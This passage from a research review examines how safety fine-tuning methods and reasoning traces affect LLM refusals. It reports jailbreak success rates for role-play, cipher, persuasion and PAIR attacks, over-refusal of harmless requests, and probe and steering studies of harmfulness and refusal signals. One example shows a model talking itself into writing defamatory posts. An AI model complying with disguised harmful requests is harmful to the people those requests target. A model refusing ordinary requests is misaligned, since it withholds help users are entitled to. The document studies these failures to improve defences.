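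We do not yet know whether rationale-DPO makes refusals more sensitive to harm. Researchers could test this by training models on the same refusal pairs with no rationale, a general rationale or a detailed one, then comparing the models on matched pairs of requests.

### Reasoning from guidelines

Wang and colleagues, whose refusal-trained models often failed on disguised requests, used SFT to train models to reason before answering. They gave GPT-4o harmful requests and written guidelines to work in steps, reflect on its progress, give its reasoning a safety score between 0 and 1, and check the lowest score before answering. Other models filtered out responses that ignored the guidelines or didn't refuse.

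The researchers then deleted the guidelines from the requests and trained Llama 3.1 on the remaining traces and refusals. This technique, context distillation, teaches a model to behave as if the instructions were still there.

Attack success fell for all four kinds of disguise. With role-play, it fell from 45.5% to 4% in the 8B model and from 70% to 4% in the 70B model. With the pretend cipher, it fell to zero in both. Past-tense requests still succeeded 17% of the time against the 8B model and 19% against the 70B model, and persuasive requests succeeded 44% and 38% of the time, respectively.

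The models could also apply a guideline they hadn't trained on. Many attacks from PAIR, the automated method that keeps rewriting a request, set up an imaginary role or scene, so the researchers added a guideline about such roles to the prompt. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 14% against the reasoning-trained 8B model and from 58% to 4% against the 70B version. Against the models trained on plain refusals, it stayed at 96% for the 8B model and fell only from 94% to 84% for the 70B.

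This is quite good evidence that reasoning training helps a model apply a rule it is given. It's weaker evidence that the model recognises harm, because a guideline about imaginary roles might also make it refuse harmless stories. Wang and colleagues checked usefulness with coding, maths and tool-use tasks, which wouldn't reveal such refusals.

Methods that don't use written reasoning can also produce such gains. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, guideline training reduced the success rate of persuasive requests from 32% to 26%. Two methods that act on the model's internal representations, without reasoning traces, reduced it to 2% and 4%.

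### Deliberative alignment and the unsafe behaviour that remains

OpenAI introduced a similar method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. Developers give a reasoning model a request and the safety policy for that type of request, and the model writes a trace that applies the policy and then an answer. A reward model filters out poor examples. Developers then remove the policy from the request and use SFT to train a model on the traces and answers, so that it learns to recall the relevant policy. Reinforcement learning usually follows.

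In OpenAI's version, a model can learn from traces it wrote itself. Other researchers have used the method to pass safety reasoning from a stronger teacher model to a weaker student model. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and teachers with up to 70 billion. Their results may not hold for OpenAI's much larger models.

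The students improved against unfamiliar attacks, but by very different amounts. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 18% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% in Llama 3.2 1B. Safer teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, yet some did worse than smaller ones at making a given student safe.

Unsafe behaviour also varied between attempts. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time. This is a stronger result than finding one safe response among many, but these student models still hadn't learned to refuse such requests consistently.

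Pathmanathan and Huang trace the student's unsafe responses to the original model, before training. When both models were given the same request and response, their token probabilities differed less on average if the response was unsafe, and their hidden states were also more alike. They then drew eight responses and kept the one whose final hidden state was least like the original model's. Compared with taking a single response, this reduced attack success by 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. It also helped after reinforcement learning, so that stage hadn't removed the problem.

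Choosing the response that the student was most certain about raised attack success by 46% to 87%, so confidence is a poor guide to safety in these models.

The link to the original model is plausible but only a correlation. The training taught the students to reason about safety and refuse, so a response that does this will look unlike the original model's, whatever makes the other responses unsafe. Choosing the least similar response may also mean choosing a refusal, which would be a mistake on a harmless request. Pathmanathan and Huang didn't measure over-refusal, but scores on maths and general-knowledge questions fell by 8% and 11%.

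### Separate preferences for the trace and the answer

When a response contains a reasoning trace, DPO treats the trace and the answer as one text. Suppose the rejected response to the filing cabinet request contains correct reasoning that theft is wrong, followed by instructions for committing it. DPO lowers the probability of both the good reasoning and the bad answer.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, give each part its own loss:

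L = w_t · L_trace + w_a · L_answer

L_trace is the DPO loss calculated only from the tokens in the two traces, and L_answer is the same for the answers. The weights depend on which part accounts for more of the difference in harm. GPT-4o scores every trace and answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (very harmful). If d_t is the rejected trace's score minus the chosen trace's score, and d_a is the same difference for the answers, then

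w_t = d_t / (d_t + d_a)

w_a = d_a / (d_t + d_a)

In the filing cabinet example, the rejected trace might score 0.1 and the rejected answer 0.9, while both parts of the chosen response score 0. The weights are then 0.1 for the trace and 0.9 for the answer, so training mostly corrects the answer and changes the reasoning little. If the rejected response had the safer trace, w_t would be negative, and training would favour that trace over the chosen one.

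The signal is less reliable for the trace than for the answer. When Hu and colleagues reworded the instructions to GPT-4o, its new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for traces. Traces may be harder to judge, because a good one often has to discuss the harm.

### Reasons compared with preferences

Hu and colleagues also compared training on reasons with training on preferences. They began with SFT on 16,000 general requests and 4,000 harmful ones with refusals. For reasoning SFT, they had GPT-4o add to every example a trace explaining why the request was harmful or safe and how to reach the answer. The table gives average attack success rates on SORRY-Bench's plain requests and 20 altered versions of them.

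| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal SFT | 25.99% | 11.29% | 9.22% | 30.23% |
| Reasoning SFT | 7.57% | 7.60% | 5.42% | 6.57% |
| Refusal SFT, then DPO | 9.11% | 1.04% | 1.00% | 3.78% |
| Reasoning SFT, then weighted DPO | 3.41% | 0.58% | 0.81% | 0.91% |

The DPO run started from the model trained on plain refusals, so it shows what preferences can do without reasoning traces. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO reduced attack success by about 8 percentage points, while adding traces to the SFT data reduced it by about 4. The comparison is uneven because DPO added a training stage and more data.

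The source of that data is also unclear. Hu and colleagues say this row uses preferences from BeaverTails, but elsewhere they say they built "the DPO dataset" from disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The weighted version certainly used the WildJailbreak requests, with the model's own responses. The last two rows may therefore differ in data as well as in starting point and loss.

A separate test on Llama-3.1-8B used the same data for both losses. Attack success was 1.83% with ordinary DPO and 0.81% with the weighted version. About four-fifths of this gap came from encoded requests, where the ordinary DPO model's results varied widely between encodings. On the plain requests, the rates were identical. So the weighting may help, but much less than adding preferences does.

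Reasoning SFT did outperform DPO in other languages for the two models on which DPO did worst. Translated requests succeeded against Llama-2-7B 26% of the time after DPO and 8% after reasoning SFT. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 13% and 8%.

Developers have to train a model to reason about safety, because general reasoning ability isn't enough. Attacks on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model built for difficult reasoning tasks, had an average success rate of 47% on the same benchmark.

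Hu and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, so none of these figures shows whether the models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also built their preference pairs from WildJailbreak's harmful requests and left out its harmless ones. Scores on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions mostly held up.

### Do preferences simply make models refuse more?

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured both attack success and over-refusal. They trained three base models with refusal SFT, reasoning SFT or ORPO, mainly to see how each method changes refusal inside the model. The first three columns below give attack success on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and over-refusal on XSTest. We can compare the methods by subtracting the over-refusal rate from the share of attacks that failed, which gives a rough version of the harm gap. The last two columns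 show the result for each set of attacks.

| Model and training | Wild-Jailbreak | Strong-REJECT | XSTest over-refusal | Gap, Wild-Jailbreak | Gap, Strong-REJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% | −7 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 12 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% | 44 | 64 |
| Gemma-2-9B, refusal SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 20 | 33 |
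| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 61 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 65 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B, refusal SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% | 2 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% | 39 | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 49 | 64 |

The Gemma results look like a direct trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. The model trained with ORPO stopped nearly all the attacks but refused almost a third of the harmless requests, while the model trained with reasoning SFT refused hardly any harmless requests but let through 39% of the WildJailbreak attacks.

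The other two models complicate this. On Llama, ORPO did better than reasoning SFT on every measure, including over-refusal. On all three models, ORPO also stopped more attacks than refusal SFT while refusing fewer harmless requests, so its advantage over refusal SFT can't come from simply refusing more often. ORPO had a larger gap than reasoning SFT on WildJailbreak for all three models, though only by 4 points on Gemma. On StrongREJECT, reasoning SFT had the larger gap for Gemma and Qwen.

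The training data differed too. Both kinds of SFT used Hu and colleagues' mixture of 16,000 general requests and 4,000 harmful ones. ORPO needs preference pairs, so Nguyen and colleagues used 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, apparently without the general requests. The extra safety data could explain why ORPO stopped more attacks, and the lack of general requests could explain some of its over-refusal.

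The BeaverTails responses may also have helped ORPO avoid over-refusal, since many of the chosen ones probably don't flatly decline. ORPO's advantage over refusal SFT could therefore come from more varied responses rather than from the comparison with rejected ones. Researchers would have to train both methods on the same requests and chosen responses to separate these explanations. The results may not apply to DPO, which generalised better than ORPO in Janiak and colleagues' experiments.

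### Does reasoning make refusals more selective?

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with refusal SFT and with reasoning SFT, using the same requests for both. Reasoning SFT led to less over-refusal on all three models. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In one example, Gemma was asked where to buy a can of Coke, a question like the one Llama 2 had refused. In its reasoning trace, Gemma classified this as a simple question about an ordinary product.

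The effect ranged from 17 percentage points on Llama to 38 on Qwen. One possible reason is that Gemma and Qwen consistently wrote a reasoning trace before answering, while Llama sometimes skipped it. Llama also had the highest over-refusal after reasoning training. The researchers' examples suggest this explanation but can't confirm it. The researchers could test it by comparing Llama's over-refusal on requests where it did and didn't write a trace.

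Other reasoning models show that a reasoning trace doesn't guarantee selective refusals. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 safer. Four earlier methods, SafeChain, STAR-1, R1-Act and RealSafe-R1, use SFT on examples of safety reasoning. Their own method, SAVeR², uses a little SFT followed by reinforcement learning. All of the resulting models reason before they answer.

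| Training | Over-refusal on XSTest | Average over-refusal, three benchmarks | Average safety, two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 3% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 0% | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| R1-Act | 39% | 49.3% | 78.8% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61% | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², no harmless lookalikes | 42% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless lookalikes | 10% | 22.3% | 96.1% |

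A reasoning trace can evidently lead to a refusal as easily as to an answer. If every safety trace in the training data ends by finding harm, a model may learn to write "this request is harmful" as automatically as "I'm sorry". The surface trigger then affects the trace instead of the first words of the reply.

Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to SAVeR²'s training cut average over-refusal by more than half and lowered safety by about three points. On these requests, training rewarded the model for reasoning that the request was safe, for giving an answer that agreed with the reasoning, and for being useful. One of the three over-refusal benchmarks came from the same source as the new training requests, but the improvement was also large on the other two. As in ordinary refusal training, the model needed examples of harmless requests that look suspicious.

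Hu and colleagues combined reasoning with preferences but didn't measure over-refusal, which Nguyen and colleagues measured without that combination. A natural next experiment to address this gap would be to test weighted DPO on matched harmful and harmless requests.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

Reasoning before an answer can help only if the answer follows from it, and Wang and colleagues found that it doesn't automatically do so. With their smaller SFT dataset, adding step-by-step reasoning reduced the success rate of role-play attacks only from 31.5% to 30%. Telling the model to reflect on its reasoning and score it brought the rate down to 11%, but the model still sometimes gave its reasoning a safety score of 0.0 and then wrote the harmful answer. Adding a final check, in which the model restates the score and what follows from it, reduced the rate to 4.5%.

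Hu and colleagues looked for similar mismatches in their reasoning SFT model. About 15% of its failures combined good reasoning with an unsafe answer, or bad reasoning with a safe one. In the rest, the reasoning and the answer were presumably both unsafe, so making answers agree with the reasoning would fix only a small share of the failures.

A simple calculation shows why. Let q be the probability that the trace judges a harmful request to be safe. Let a be the probability of a harmful answer after that mistake, and b the probability of a harmful answer after the trace has correctly found harm. The overall probability of a harmful answer is

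q·a + (1 − q)·b

With invented values of 0.30 for q, 0.95 for a and 0.08 for b, the model gives a harmful answer about 34% of the time. If the answer always agreed with the trace, a would be 1 and b would be 0, and the rate would still be 30%.

### How reasoning can lead to compliance

Once a model has written that a request is safe, it predicts its answer from text that includes that judgement, so the reasoning trace can make compliance more likely. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which their Llama model, after reasoning SFT, was asked for social media posts that used hints to spread a damaging claim about a public figure. In its trace, the model described the task as creative and persuasive writing, in effect considering the form of the request and overlooking the harm. It concluded that the request was safe and wrote the posts.

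The benchmark results fit this account. Reasoning SFT did much better than refusal SFT on StrongREJECT for Llama and Gemma, but on the more elaborate disguises in WildJailbreak it helped only slightly and made no clear difference for Qwen. An elaborate story gives a model more material for an innocent interpretation. However, a single example can't show how often this happens, and the disguises may just be harder to see through. Sun and colleagues also warn that long deliberation can lead a model towards accommodating a harmful request, and that a trace may contain dangerous details even if the model refuses in its final answer.

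A safe answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, either. Sun and colleagues used a benchmark that scores the two separately. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, gave safe answers 99% of the time, but its reasoning met the benchmark's standard only 49% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95% and 38%. After SAVeR² training, which rewards the reasoning directly, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning met the standard 73% of the time. In a smaller model, removing the reward for agreement between the reasoning and the answer cut the score on this benchmark from 78 to 48.

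Even a sound trace might not cause the refusal, and removing the trace is one way to check. Hu and colleagues added a marker to the prompt that was meant to make their weighted-DPO model skip its reasoning. Attack success rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%, so by the end of training the model hardly needed to write out its reasons in order to refuse. The traces may still have shaped what it learned.

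## What measurements inside the model show

A model's stated reason for refusing may not be the real cause, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a request. Activations can show whether the model represents a request as harmful, and sometimes whether that representation causes the refusal.

### Probes, directions and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They run the model on requests labelled harmful or harmless and record the hidden state h at one layer and one token, usually the last. The model's own parameters stay fixed. A logistic probe then estimates the probability that the request is harmful as

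p = σ(w · h + b)

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. High accuracy on new requests means that the hidden state contains information that separates the two sets, but the model may not use that information. A probe could probably tell whether a request was in French, for example, even if the language had no effect on refusal.

A refusal direction comes from a simpler calculation, a difference of means:

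r = (average h over harmful requests) − (average h over harmless requests)

If the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, r points from answering towards refusing. It also contains anything else that differs between the two sets on average. Suppose harm adds a vector u to the hidden state and the opening "Explain the steps to" adds a vector v. If every harmful request has that opening and no harmless one does, r is u + v. If the opening is equally common in both sets, v cancels and r is u. Matched requests are therefore useful for measuring a model as well as for training it.

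To find out what causes a refusal, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the response changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state. Activation patching replaces the hidden state at one layer with the state from another request. Nguyen and colleagues patched states from harmless requests into runs on harmful ones and measured

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

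where L is the score of the likeliest refusal token minus the score of the likeliest compliance token. An effect of 1 means that the patch made the model lean towards answering as much as it does for the harmless request, and 0 means that it changed nothing.

Interventions can also mislead, because they may put the model in a state that no real request would produce. When Nguyen and colleagues steered their Llama model strongly towards refusal after SFT, its score on general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero. A refusal from a model in that state would be weak evidence of what normally makes it refuse.

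### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In a 2025 study, Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful at the request's last word, and by whether the model refused it at the end of the full prompt. They computed a direction at each point. In Llama 2, the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests made the models refuse, so it remained unclear whether the two directions represented different things.

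Zhao and colleagues asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the models normally answer "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that, of the two, only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement.

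The conclusion about harmfulness is convincing, because the steering produced an answer that doesn't sound like a refusal. The conclusion about refusal is weaker, because steering towards refusal would favour the word "No", which could hide a change in judgement. In one of the researchers' examples, adding the refusal direction to a request about bomb-making also changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", and that surely doesn't mean the model now considered bombs harmless. When a reader questioned the term "refusal", Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may only elicit refusal words, which isn't the same as declining to answer.

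If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a trigger could affect either one. The table shows what different combinations of the two signals would suggest, using as examples a request to steal papers from a cabinet and a request to retrieve one's own papers.

| Request | Harmfulness signal | Response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal papers | High | Refuses | Recognised harm may be causing the refusal |
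| Steal papers | High | Answers | The model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it |
| Steal papers | Low | Refuses | A trigger or general caution happens to give the right result |
| Steal papers | Low | Answers | The model misses the harm |
| Retrieve own papers | Low | Refuses | A trigger or general caution causes the refusal directly |
| Retrieve own papers | High | Refuses | A trigger makes the request register as harmful |

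Zhao and colleagues found cases where models recognised a request as harmful but did not refuse it. A detector based on their harmfulness signal caught 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 by using persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. Even training a model to accept harmful requests left the signal largely unchanged. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused tended to group with other harmless requests at the last word, so those refusals seem to have come from something other than recognised harm.

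Different ways of disguising a harmful request affect different signals inside the model. According to *HARC* (2026), one role-play attack lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, an automated rewriting attack lowered the harmfulness signal, and an attack that hid the request in code lowered both. A model that complies with a disguised request may therefore have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it but still not refused, and its response alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

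Refusal can also fail late in the computation. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary how much computation they use for each token. A probe at layer 16 strongly identified certain requests as harmful, but changing a single later decision about a layer turned the model's refusal into a harmful answer.

Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. If so, training on one kind of harm could make a model refuse other kinds by strengthening a shared refusal response, without teaching it a general concept of harm.

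### Recognition and execution

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction between a recognition axis and an execution axis. Attention heads move information between tokens in a model, and the researchers first switched off the ones most important for refusal. They then found the recognition axis using a probe that separated harmful from harmless requests in the altered model.

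For the execution axis, they measured how switching off the heads changed the hidden state, then trained a probe to separate the changes for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. In terms of averages, this isolates

(harmful, heads on − harmful, heads off) − (harmless, heads on − harmless, heads off)

so any side effect that is the same for both kinds of request cancels. The two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In deep layers they were about as unrelated as two random directions.

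The researchers then steered three chat models along the recognition axis while giving them 100 ambiguous requests, such as how to make someone sleep. They also steered the models along the execution axis on ordinary harmless requests from the Alpaca and Guanaco datasets. The models had refused none of these before steering.

| Model | Ambiguous requests read as harmful | Share of those refused | Alpaca refused | Guanaco refused |
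|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% | 96% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% | 42% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% | 18% | 28% |

Wu and colleagues call this a double dissociation, meaning that each axis can act without the other. The execution results support half of that claim, since steering could make the models refuse harmless requests, though it often failed in Mistral and Qwen. The recognition results support the other half only in Llama. In Mistral and Qwen, making a request seem harmful nearly always led to a refusal, as we would expect if a model's refusals respond to reasons.

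Even Llama's result is less striking than it looks. Half of the requests asked for stories or descriptions, and Llama mostly responded to the harmful reading with darker content and a warning. A model doesn't always need to refuse to write a grim scene, so Llama may have detected a dark theme and correctly treated it as no reason to refuse.

Wu and colleagues also switched off the refusal heads, which normally produce refusals, and then strengthened the recognition signal. The model never refused, but this shows only that no other route produced refusals.

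All these experiments used finished chat models from several developers, so they can't show whether SFT or preference optimization created the separation between harmfulness and refusal or strengthened the link between them.

### Switching off the heads used for reasoning

Hu and colleagues, who developed the weighted form of DPO, first tested whether existing refusals depend on reasoning. They trained a logistic probe on each attention head of several chat models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, for each of two tasks. Safety probes distinguished harmful requests from ordinary search questions, and reasoning probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers to commonsense questions.

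The safety probes were almost 100% accurate in every layer. The reasoning probes stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, through the first 11 layers and rose to a little over 60% in later layers. Hu and colleagues switched off the tenth of the heads in those first 11 layers whose reasoning probes had scored highest. After retraining, the reasoning probes fell to around 50% in every layer, while the safety probes stayed near 100%. They concluded that the models refuse harmful requests without understanding why they are harmful.

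The safety probes can't support that conclusion, because they measure whether two sets of requests can be told apart, not whether the model refuses. The harmful requests came mainly from AdvBench and BeaverTails, and the harmless ones were factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, so the sets differ in subject and wording as well as in harm. The probes were nearly perfect in the very first layers, before the model has done much to combine the words into a meaning, which suggests that the words alone may be enough to tell the sets apart.

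The reasoning probes were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much. Many of the heads identified as important for reasoning could also have been chosen by luck. Each probe was tested on about 300 examples, so the accuracy of a probe that was only guessing would typically vary by about 3 percentage points. The first 11 layers of Llama-2-7B have 352 heads, and if every probe on them were guessing, the best tenth would still score roughly 54% or more. Switching off the chosen heads did some damage, but Hu and colleagues don't compare this with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

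Their appendix has more direct evidence from the models' responses. They gave the models the same kinds of input before and after switching off the heads, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether the responses were safe.

| Model | Commonsense accuracy: before | After | Safe responses: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4% | 23.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7% | 33.4% | 99.6% | 100% |
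| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3% | 32.8% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Commonsense accuracy fell sharply, and in the smallest Llama 2 model it came close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Safety hardly changed. This is reasonable evidence that the models can respond safely to plain harmful requests without the attention heads they need for commonsense questions.

This result still doesn't show that the models lack understanding. A person can see with very little reasoning that a request for help with a bombing is dangerous, and a model might recognise this just as easily. But a model that reacted only to the word "bomb" would produce the same results. Llama Guard would also tend to rate nonsense as safe, so a badly damaged model could keep a high safety score without refusing anything.

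Hu and colleagues didn't test harmless lookalikes or disguised requests in this experiment. A further test could give the models matched harmful and harmless requests before and after switching off the heads. A model that relied on wording would refuse both kinds in both conditions. If a model could tell them apart only while the heads were on, that would be good evidence that some refusals depend on reasoning.

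### Probes that learn surface patterns

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmfulness probes learn surface patterns. They trained these classifiers on the last hidden state of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy was usually above 98% on new requests from the same datasets. A simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases usually scored above 95%.

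The probes then performed very poorly on other datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on harmful questions from BeaverTails and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, classified only 41.7% of AdvBench's harmful requests as harmful. When trained on a different set of harmful questions, the figure was 15.2%, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama it was 0.4%. AdvBench's requests are commands, as are many of Alpaca's harmless ones, so the probes may have learned to classify questions as harmful and commands as safe.

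In a more controlled test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones but kept the grammar, so "making a bomb" became "making bread". It then paraphrased these cleaned requests. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. The correct label for the cleaned and paraphrased requests is "harmless".

| Model | Original test data | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
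|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes labelled about three-quarters of the cleaned requests harmful, although the harm was gone, but mostly labelled them correctly once their form changed. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless requests. Some of the cleaned requests may have been odd, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacement words that resembled the originals. Even so, the probes clearly relied on more than whether a request was harmful.

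The hidden states may still contain a better signal that these probes failed to find. Every harmful training request came from one dataset and every harmless one from another, so training did not penalize a probe for relying on differences in form. Refusal pairs create the same problem for the model itself. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. But the paper reports this result only for the original datasets, where wording alone largely reveals the answer. The cleaned requests would have been a much better test.

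They also compared chat models with their base versions, which had no instruction or safety training. Probe accuracy was almost the same on both, above 99% on familiar data and 33% to 47% on AdvBench. So a probe can separate harmful datasets from harmless ones even in a model that hasn't learned to refuse. Hu and colleagues' safety probes might also have been nearly perfect before any refusal training. If so, their accuracy is little evidence of what that training taught.

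Pretraining may nevertheless supply a signal that refusal training uses. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory post, reports that steering the finished chat model with directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect, while directions from any later stage of training worked much better. This suggests that post-training strengthens or reshapes an existing signal, though that signal could include surface features as well as harm.

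A signal that grows with depth is similarly ambiguous. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found that the average harmfulness signal rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful requests and stayed near zero for harmless ones. This is consistent with gradual processing of a request's meaning. But the requests came from WildGuard's dataset, where commands are linked to harm, so a growing response to the form of the requests could have contributed.

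Zhao and colleagues' results are harder to explain by wording alone than ordinary probe accuracy, which depends only on separating two datasets. Inside the models, harmless requests that were refused still grouped with other harmless ones, and steering changed how the models answered a direct question about harm.

### How training methods change refusal directions

Nguyen and colleagues compared the refusal directions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models after refusal SFT, reasoning SFT and ORPO. In all three, the refusal SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine similarity between refusal SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

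The directions also differed in strength. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless requests peaked between layers 22 and 30 after refusal SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning SFT. Learning from preferences, at least with ORPO, therefore seems to change the internal pattern of refusal less than learning to reason does. DPO, which lacks ORPO's imitation term, might give a different result.

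One fairly trivial reason for the difference could be that hidden states just before the response depend on which words come next. After reasoning SFT, Gemma and Qwen start by writing a trace, while the other versions can start refusing immediately. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama often skipped the trace on plain harmful requests and showed the same pattern.

The researchers also used patching to find the refusal circuit, the set of components with the largest effects on refusal. They compared attention heads with MLPs, the blocks that process each token's hidden state separately. In Llama, the strongest component after refusal SFT was a single attention head. After reasoning SFT it was an MLP in the last layer, and after ORPO the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after all three kinds of training. In Gemma, the effects were spread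 fairly evenly after refusal SFT and ORPO, but unevenly after reasoning SFT.

Some of these rankings aren't very stable. Nguyen and colleagues resampled the requests and compared each new ranking of components with the original. For Gemma, the average rank correlation was 0.93 after reasoning SFT but only 0.45 after refusal SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. ORPO also used different training data, so the data, rather than the loss, may have changed its circuit.

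The larger problem is that the location of a computation doesn't identify the rule it follows. A model could use an MLP to respond to the word "steal" or an attention head to work out who owns the papers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attention heads are more sensitive to particular words, which might explain why some of their SFT models were vulnerable to role-play and similar disguises. But they didn't change individual words and check whether those heads responded.

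Models with similar directions can also behave very differently. Gemma's refusal SFT and ORPO versions had fairly similar directions, but the ORPO version was far more resistant to attacks. The researchers computed every direction and circuit from harmful and harmless requests that weren't closely matched, so the measurements include differences in subject and wording.

When Nguyen and colleagues steered the ORPO-trained version of Gemma away from refusal, it refused 20.4% of XSTest's harmless requests instead of 31.6%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Some of its over-refusal therefore came from a general lean towards refusing that did little to stop attacks. In Qwen after refusal SFT, similar steering reduced over-refusal from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised attack success from 31.2% to 39.6%, so the lean towards refusing did more to stop attacks in Qwen than in Gemma.

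### A probe test with matched requests

A better test would use requests that surface features can't separate. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, built one for models that answer questions about images. They had found that using the same photograph for harmful and harmless requests wasn't enough, because the text alone gave away the label. With a blank grey image as input, a probe still scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

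One study used groups of examples that combined safe and hazardous scenes with requests to describe something or act on it. Only requests to act on a hazardous scene were unsafe, such as a request to serve spoiled food. A rule based on the image alone or the text alone could identify the unsafe case in at most half of the groups, while probes on two models identified it in 95.8% and 93.0% of the groups.

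But probes that combined separately processed images and text also reached 93.0% and 85.9%. A probe could do fairly well by adding evidence of a hazard to evidence of an action, even if the model itself had not combined them. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating a successful probe as evidence of a mechanism. A probe on text might add up suspicious words in the same way.

Requests that contain exactly the same words would rule this out:

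- **Harmful:** How do I open the cabinet that belongs to my colleague, not to me, and take the papers?
- **Harmless:** How do I open the cabinet that belongs to me, not to my colleague, and take the papers?

A classifier that only counts words must give these two requests the same score. To do better, a probe needs information about who owns the cabinet. It could still learn that "belongs to me" is a safe phrase, so researchers would need to use many sentence structures and several kinds of harm, including some that appear only in the test. They should put both requests in a pair in the same set, either training or test, and count how often the harmful one gets the higher score, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

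Running the same probe test on the base model would show how much of the signal existed before refusal training. If the probe is already accurate on new pairs, refusal training probably did not teach the model to recognise those harms, though it might have taught the model to act on them.

Patching could test that link by exchanging hidden states between two requests that differ only in harm, and separately between two that differ only in a trigger. If refusal depends on harm, the first exchange should change the model's response and the second should have little effect. *SafeDepth* includes an example of the first exchange, between a request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and a request for one on exploiting them. Inserting the harmful request's state changed how the model framed its refusal, but the response stayed on the harmless task.

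Running both exchanges before and after DPO on ordinary refusal pairs would show whether training strengthened the effect of harm, the effect of the trigger, or both. Repeating them after DPO with matched requests would show whether the matched data changed what causes refusals or only how often they occur.
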